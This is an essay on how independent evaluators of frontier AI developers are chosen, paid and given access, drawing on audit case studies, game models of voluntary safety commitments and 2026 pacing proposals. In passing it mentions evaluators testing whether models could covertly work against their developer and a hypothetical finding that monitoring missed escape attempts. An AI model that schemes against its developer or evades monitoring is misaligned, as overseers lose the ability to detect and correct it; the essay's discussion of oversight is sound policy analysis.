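An outside evaluator needs a developer's closed models, training records and staff time, and sometimes its money. The developer needs any one evaluator far less, so it can give early access to evaluators it likes and stop inviting the others, without asking for a favourable finding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

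SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall but had no way to get the other 16 days.

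An evaluator may also soften its own reports. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that worries about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

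METR said in another report that it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. But it also said it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, because they give it access to unreleased models and don't charge it for all the computing power it uses on their products. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. These are hard to avoid in a small field, where most people who understand frontier models have worked with people who build them. Such ties can gradually lead an evaluator to favour the companies it evaluates, even if no one acts in bad faith.

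### Power that a contract doesn't show

An evaluator and a developer are formally equal, since either can refuse to sign the contract. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that research on polycentric governance has paid too little attention to power. They use three types of power that Morrison (2017) developed from cases such as forestry, fisheries and climate policy.

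Power by design comes from written rules, such as contracts. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Whoever defines "confidential" in such a contract has a good deal of control over what the evaluator can publish.

Pragmatic power comes from how people carry out the rules. A developer may agree by contract to provide all relevant records, but its staff decide which records are relevant and how quickly to look for them. The missing transcripts at OpenAI may have been an honest oversight, but the investigators still had less time to read them.

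Developers can use framing power, the ability to shape what others see as the problem, to influence evaluations. If a developer asks evaluators whether its model behaves badly, the evaluators may do excellent work without ever asking whether managers ignored a warning about the model. A contract clause giving evaluators the final say over their reports would not change which questions the developer asked them to answer.

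### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make private auditors more honest comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years.

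Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to the audits. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
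3. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of factories, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. These visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest people.

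The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) compared with factories under the old system. This average drop was modest, but it came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator. Better information reduced pollution because the regulator could punish factories for what the auditors found.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator had helped with the study from the start, approving the changes and joining the study team. It adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

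AI evaluators have a harder job than the Gujarat auditors. A developer can refuse most evaluators, whereas a factory could not legally refuse an audit. A second inspector could also measure the same smoke, but two competent teams may reach different conclusions about an AI model because they used different prompts.

### Breast implants, an aircraft and a clothing factory

Some failures of private checking would have happened no matter who paid the checker. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP chose and paid, had approved its quality controls since 1997. TÜV announced its visits, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and prepare false records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when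 an estimated 300,000 women had PIP implants.

TÜV's job was mainly to check the company's quality system, and the rules didn't clearly require it to test the implants. EU law now requires certifiers to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years and to test product samples. Governments also vet the certifiers more strictly, but manufacturers still choose and pay them.

The main problem with the checks on the Boeing 737 MAX was that many of the people doing them for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, worked for Boeing. Boeing made the aircraft's flight-control software much more powerful during development, and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the change. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

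After the two crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that helps the FAA protect the employees who do this work. The FAA must approve each of them, and managers may not interfere with them. The law also makes manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. Congress kept delegation because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do all the work itself, so Boeing still employs the checkers.

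The third case is Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified that the factory met SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA had left the inspection to a local subcontractor. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but working exits would have saved many of the victims.

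Nobody who relied on the certificate had checked the building, and the workers who knew about the locked doors had no safe way to correct the inspectors. Clothing brands and unions extended the Bangladesh Accord's approach to Pakistan in 2023, after the workers had waited more than ten years for this reform.

The PIP case is most relevant to evaluators who see only what a developer shows them, and the Boeing case to evaluators who work inside the company. The Karachi fire shows the danger of certificates that give little information about how the inspector reached a conclusion.

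### How much assurance a report gives

AI evaluators have often avoided claiming too much. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. But if a developer names METR in a safety report, readers may still assume that METR approved the release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, while at the highest they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Accountants similarly distinguish a review, in which they report that they noticed nothing wrong, from a full audit, in which they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion.

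Under the proposal, auditors would also examine the whole company, not only its models. A model might pass every test while the developer stores its weights carelessly or lets staff switch off the monitoring. Auditors would therefore need secure, timely access to internal information, as well as expertise and good governance of their own. The proposal discusses the risks of letting a company pay for its own audit, and the alternatives.

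Readers would know from a published level how much a company could have hidden from the auditor. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Someone who reads only that METR reviewed the report would not know about this limit.

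### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The table shows which evaluators the two companies had appointed by early December.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit on its work or independence |
|---|---|---|
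| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests, including attempts to cause misbehaviour | Belongs to Accenture, a business partner of Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
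| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

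METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

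These terms followed hard bargaining. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. Its agreement with METR, announced ten days later, was much closer to its September promise.

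Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic says evaluators should own no stake in the company and not depend on it for money or operations (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Accenture does not appear to meet that standard. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get used to working together.

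OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

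The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have much less access than employees. They cannot use the company's internal messaging system, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also often approves individual members of the evaluation teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI selects which of its staff Apollo's team can speak to.

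It is less clear who pays for the work at OpenAI. METR says it takes no money from developers, but it is uncertain whether the other three do. Goodfire is a private company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. A company that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to please that developer.

Employees may also be afraid to help evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may decide that speaking frankly to evaluators such as Apollo isn't worth the risk.

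### Money and the choice of evaluator

The obvious lesson from Gujarat is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. A simple calculation shows why the parts of that reform work well together. Suppose an evaluator gains G from pleasing a developer with a false report. If back-checks catch a false report with probability p, and an evaluator that is caught loses L, lying pays whenever

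G > p × L

If an evaluator expects $2 million of future work from a developer and back-checks catch one false report in ten, it would have to lose more than $20 million when caught to be deterred from filing one. That is probably more than many small evaluators have. If somebody else assigns the evaluator's work, its gain from pleasing the developer might fall to $100,000, and a loss of just over $1 million would be enough.

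Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR works without payment from developers but still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A pool funded by a levy on developers would help evaluators who need fees, but it would do little for METR unless developers also lost the power to deny it access.

A central pool can still cause problems if companies can choose who runs it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it from another federal regulator, and its fees moved too. Countrywide nearly collapsed the following year, and Congress later abolished the office, which had a reputation for leniency. An AI levy should therefore go to a body that developers cannot leave.

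Assigning evaluators at random is harder in a small field. A founder of a non-profit that promotes independent verification told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and few of them can test for every danger. A public body could keep a separate list of evaluators for each subject and draw from it at random. Even if only three teams could test for biological risks, a developer couldn't know in advance which one it would get. A second team could later repeat some of the tests on a saved copy of the same model, much like a back-check.

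### Access and secrets

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fails because Anthropic chose METR and could decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or remove one after an unwelcome report.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission could appoint METR or Apollo, whose access would then depend on a public order instead of the developer's goodwill. Lawyers could dispute whether this power, like the Commission's others, covers a model used only inside the company. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors from 2028, but the developers will choose them.

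Developers have two serious objections to wider access. One is security, because each additional person or computer with access to model weights gives thieves another target. The other is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. For example, records of how a developer rewarded its model during training might explain why the model cheats, but they would also be especially valuable to a competitor.

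Evaluators can reduce both risks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes controls that restrict which programs can run on METR's computers and let researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. METR's team embedded at Anthropic also keeps its work from METR colleagues on other projects. Such separation seems better than forbidding evaluators to work for two developers at once, an option discussed in the autumn negotiations, because the few good evaluators would soon run out under that rule.

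Developers have also considered having employees watch evaluators work. This might prevent a leak, but an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of a colleague. In October METR asked for private interviews with staff, and the firings at OpenAI make that request more important. A law could protect employees who give evaluators safety information through an agreed secure channel, without letting them send model weights to anyone they like.

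The security argument is a good reason to control where evaluators read sensitive material and which technical details they publish, but a poor reason to let the developer approve their conclusions. A thief would learn almost nothing about how to copy the model from a finding such as "the monitoring missed several escape attempts". When a detail is too dangerous to publish but matters to the conclusion, evaluators could send an unredacted report to a regulator, who could judge whether the public version is fair.

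### Liability

Courts could also make evaluators pay damages for careless work. Women with PIP implants sued TÜV, which argued that it was also a victim of the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

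The threat of such a judgment gives a large certification company a reason to test more carefully. But it might drive a small non-profit out of AI testing, or encourage it to write reports too cautious to rely on. Insurance and a cap on damages would help evaluators who make honest mistakes. Independent researchers who test public models without an invitation need protection from developers. In 2024 more than 200 researchers asked developers for a "safe harbor" because they feared account bans and lawsuits, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

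Liability also makes sense only if the evaluator could have found the fault. A court could reasonably blame METR for misreading records it had, but if METR missed a danger in records that OpenAI never gave it, OpenAI should pay instead.

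## Whether voluntary commitments hold under competition

A developer may openly break a safety promise because a competitor is about to overtake it. Suppose it has promised to test every new model for a month before release. If its competitors also test for a month, the promise puts it at little disadvantage, since all customers have to wait. If one competitor skips the tests, the developer that waits may lose customers and still face the danger from that competitor's model.

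### The commitment as a game

A simple game shows how much companies must trust each other for a shared safety commitment to hold. Each company decides whether to keep the commitment without knowing what its rivals will do. The numbers are invented and represent how much the company values each result.

| | All rivals keep the commitment | At least one rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps it | 4 | 0 |
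| The company breaks it | 3 | 2 |

A company that trusts its rivals has no reason to cheat, because 4 is better than 3. But if it expects even one of them to cheat, it should cheat too. Call p the chance that all rivals keep the commitment. Keeping it is worth 4p on average, while breaking it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The company therefore keeps the commitment only if

4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

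With five rivals who decide independently, each must be about 92 percent reliable for the chance that all five keep the commitment to be about two thirds. If each is only 90 percent reliable, that chance falls to about 59 percent, and the company should break the commitment. With ten rivals, each would have to be 96 percent reliable. The commitment can thus collapse even though every company would prefer to keep it and each rival probably will.

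A penalty of 1 for breaking the commitment lowers the required chance that all rivals comply to one third, so each of five rivals needs to be only about 80 percent reliable. The rivals face the penalty too, which gives the company more reason to trust them. But if a regulator catches only half of the violations, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 and the required chance rises to one half.

Dario Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this raised the value of keeping the commitment when a rival breaks it from 0 to 1, the required chance would fall from two thirds to one half. In September, OpenAI quickly promised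 to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which fits his account. But the method only works for practices that recruits or customers know about, and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

The model leaves out a good deal:

- Companies differ. One that is far behind may gain more from cheating than one that leads. If breaking the commitment alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would break it however much it trusted its rivals, and only a penalty greater than 1 could change that. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.
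- Companies meet again. They can respond to a broken promise next time, provided they find out about it.
- Rivals' decisions aren't independent. One broken promise may persuade the other companies to break theirs, or frighten them into keeping them.
- A company can cheat a little, for example by cutting a month of tests to three weeks.
- The numbers count only what companies gain and lose, so the game can't show whether the commitment protects the public.

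### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fear of a shared disaster can make people cooperate, but it works much better if they know what would trigger the disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this in the laboratory with groups of ten students.

Each student had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth 1 euro each. For every chip a student gave up, each member of the group received 5 cents. If the group gave up fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, each member lost 15 euros. Students in some groups knew only that the loss would be between 10 and 20 euros, while those in others knew only that the required number of chips was between 100 and 200.

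When the group knew that it needed 150 chips, each student could give 15. A student who then held back a 1-euro chip would save 1 euro but lose 15, so nobody who trusted the others had a reason to cheat. When the group knew only that the required number was between 100 and 200, each extra chip above 100 reduced the chance of disaster by just one percentage point. Giving a 1-euro chip therefore brought the student 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the payment, but brought the whole group 2 euros. The students faced a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone would gain if they all gave but each did better by holding back.

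The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided the disaster, even when they didn't know exactly how much they would lose. Cooperation collapsed among groups that didn't know the threshold. Groups that knew it also largely kept their pledges, while the others pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this and later experiments and concludes that an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe "all but guaranteed", although people still cooperate more than they do with no threshold at all.

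*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail once it passed a sharp dividing line. Their results strongly supported the prediction. With the payoffs from the 2012 experiment, the line falls where the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. In a narrower range, each chip reduces the risk enough to be worth its cost to the student who gives it.

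AI developers are well on the wrong side of that line, since nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it. The experiments suggest that research narrowing down where the danger begins would do more to help developers cooperate than research on how bad a disaster would be. They are only a rough guide, though, because the students knew the odds and everyone's chips counted equally, while one AI developer could cross a dangerous threshold alone.

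A government could also set its own threshold by banning training above a certain level of capability. Companies would then know exactly when they had to stop, even though the threshold wouldn't show where the real danger lies. Since crossing it might not cause immediate harm, companies would have reason to stop there only if they faced a penalty for going further.

### The record of earlier promises

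*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. It divides the eight commitments that the White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

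The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did well on the easiest promises. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, but half the companies made no models of that kind and largely got their points by default.

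Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Nor does a high score show that the commitments changed what a company did, since it might have acted the same way without them. In terms of the game, outsiders could not estimate how reliable the companies were, and rivals without inside information would have had the same trouble. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend precise commitments with public evidence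 of compliance, such as a report from each company six months after signing.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a risk becomes too severe to accept, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. METR counted 12 companies that had published such a policy by March 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and it covered only future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took about six.

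Google had a policy, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the commitment it made in Seoul. Google denied this, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

The G7's Hiroshima process requires less of companies, since the OECD publishes their answers to its questionnaire without checking them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Their reports usefully let competitors compare what each company says it does, but a company that quietly drops a practice can leave its old answer in place until the next round.

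Anthropic is the clearest case of competition weakening a promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the game predicts, since a company has little reason to stop alone if it doubts that its rivals will stop too.

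Anthropic at least announced the change instead of ignoring the old rule, so its competitors and the public knew what to expect. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't rely much on a pledge that the company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, is the main channel developers use to exchange safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and concerning new capabilities. For example, if OpenAI finds a prompt that makes its model give dangerous biological advice, it can warn Google to check for the same weakness.

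Sharing a warning like this helps the company that sends it even if the competitor never sends one back, because an attack on any frontier model damages confidence in all of them. It's also much easier than agreeing to slow down, which works only if everyone does it.

The forum's six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum's technical reports, meant partly to help companies comply with their commitments, may have contributed. But its members are also large companies with more safety staff, and most had signed the commitments earlier than the others, so we can infer little about the forum's own effect from the gap.

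Companies in the forum still don't know whether their rivals are keeping up. OpenAI helped found the forum, but in its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, it complains that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI can evidently know about a competitor's security problems without knowing how long that competitor will test its next model.

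### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 asks companies for more internal checks than the 2023 commitments did, and brings in outsiders. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the main parts of the text. Each company promises to:

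1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't break into technical systems
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses the controls
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the work and receiving the reports

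The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The second and third promises partly address Wang and colleagues' complaint that outsiders couldn't verify what companies had done in 2023. But the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so OpenAI and xAI could both report a successful audit after very different tests. The reports also go to each company's own board, so a competitor that wants to know whether xAI is keeping its promises may learn nothing from them.

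The Accord has no penalties either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a company breaks a public promise, a state attorney general might try to sue it for misleading customers, but the Accord itself gives nobody any legal rights. It also doesn't limit how fast the signatories develop new models.

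### Proposals to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies limit their speed without halting progress. They would take enough time to make models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. The essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time.

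Eleven weeks later, the companies made more specific proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke out within hours of each other on 30 November, by which time no new law had followed the September appeals.

In his second essay, Amodei calls for legislation requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the danger were unacceptable. If a new model were much more capable than its predecessors, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. This would give people time to study the model first.

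Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait of 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may delay it further if its safety and security work isn't ready. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says Anthropic presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

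The delay, like OpenAI's pause in September, is some evidence against the game's prediction that a company won't slow down alone if it doubts its rivals. Both companies may fear a disaster of their own enough to accept a delay, or think that restraint will win them customers and friendlier laws. But Anthropic's 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. One would expect roughly this from a company that will accept some delay for safety but not fall far behind. Both companies have also kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

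OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. At the first threshold, the developer would have to prove that people can still monitor what the model does.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has begun to publish its own figures, although they could help competitors.

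A shared number would help with the problem Barrett and Dannenberg found, because every company could see the agreed threshold and how close the others were to it. But for perplexity to work as that number, developers would have to measure it on the same text in the same way, and keep that text out of the training data. A company can also train a model to use tools and break into computers without making it much better at predicting text, which may be why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

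Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the broadest answer, endorsing the British prime minister's call for a global pact based on the principle that people must always control AI. That principle doesn't specify when a developer should wait. Amodei's proposal also lacks numbers for the capability thresholds it would enforce. He would let a qualified agency, such as the American testing centre, set them.

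Neither company now asks the public to rely on promises alone. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He argues that compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because one company that refuses could endanger everyone.

### The charge of regulatory capture

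David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He means that the largest developers want rules they can afford and smaller companies can't. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks said that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He thinks the plan doesn't work at all for the many other companies that build small models for particular businesses. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that Sacks had already warned of a duopoly and a cartel in September.

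Sacks is right about fixed costs. If an audit cost $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half. But Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies. A firm that adapts a small model to sort hospital invoices wouldn't need an audit, so Sacks's example doesn't apply to the proposal as Amodei describes it.

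The charge is stronger when applied to start-ups trying to reach the frontier. A start-up would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic, and established companies could later lobby to lower the threshold. Legislators could reduce both risks by having the government pay part of the cost for new companies and by keeping developers out of decisions about the threshold.

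VandeHei and Allen mention safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. This is a good reason to worry about small models, but it also supports Sacks's suspicion that the rules could spread to the companies that build them.

Other parts of the plan don't fit his account well. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would more likely ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. That doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, but we can judge whether a 60-day wait would make anyone safer without knowing those motives.

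Some critics think the plan asks too little of the companies. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

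Competition law treats a decision by one company differently from the same decision by several companies together. Anthropic can legally delay its next model by six weeks on its own. But if Anthropic and OpenAI promise each other to wait, the promise may be an illegal agreement to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could also see it as an agreement to slow innovation. Amodei wants to slow the race between AI companies, but customers normally benefit when companies race to offer something better.

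The September statements have already led to a lawsuit. The plaintiffs claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an illegal agreement to slow AI development and may have harmed their paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements of support don't by themselves prove an agreement, but the plaintiffs could ask about any meeting where the companies discuss release dates.

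Competitors can't rely on good intentions to defend an agreement under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be making much the same claim, though perhaps with better evidence.

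Encouragement from officials may not protect companies either. In 1940 the Court rejected oil companies' defense that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices and gone along with it, because the companies needed authority from a law. By the same reasoning, Trump's signature on the White House Accord wouldn't protect its signatories if they used their meetings to agree on release dates.

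In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. An agreement among AI developers could limit competition on safety in the same way. If they all promised to test for exactly 30 days, none would have to worry about a competitor that tested for 60 and advertised it. A joint standard should therefore set a minimum and leave each company free to do more.

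Much useful cooperation is already legal. Developers can probably share technical details of an attack or help write a common test. In 2014, the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause legal problems, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But their statement dealt with technical data and doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace or release dates. Holland & Knight says a law on joint research also gives only partial protection.

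An agreement that no company releases a model until it passes a shared test would be harder to judge. The companies could say they had agreed only on safety, but the agreement might delay every model for months. A court would probably ask whether the test measured a real danger and whether a less restrictive rule would have worked as well.

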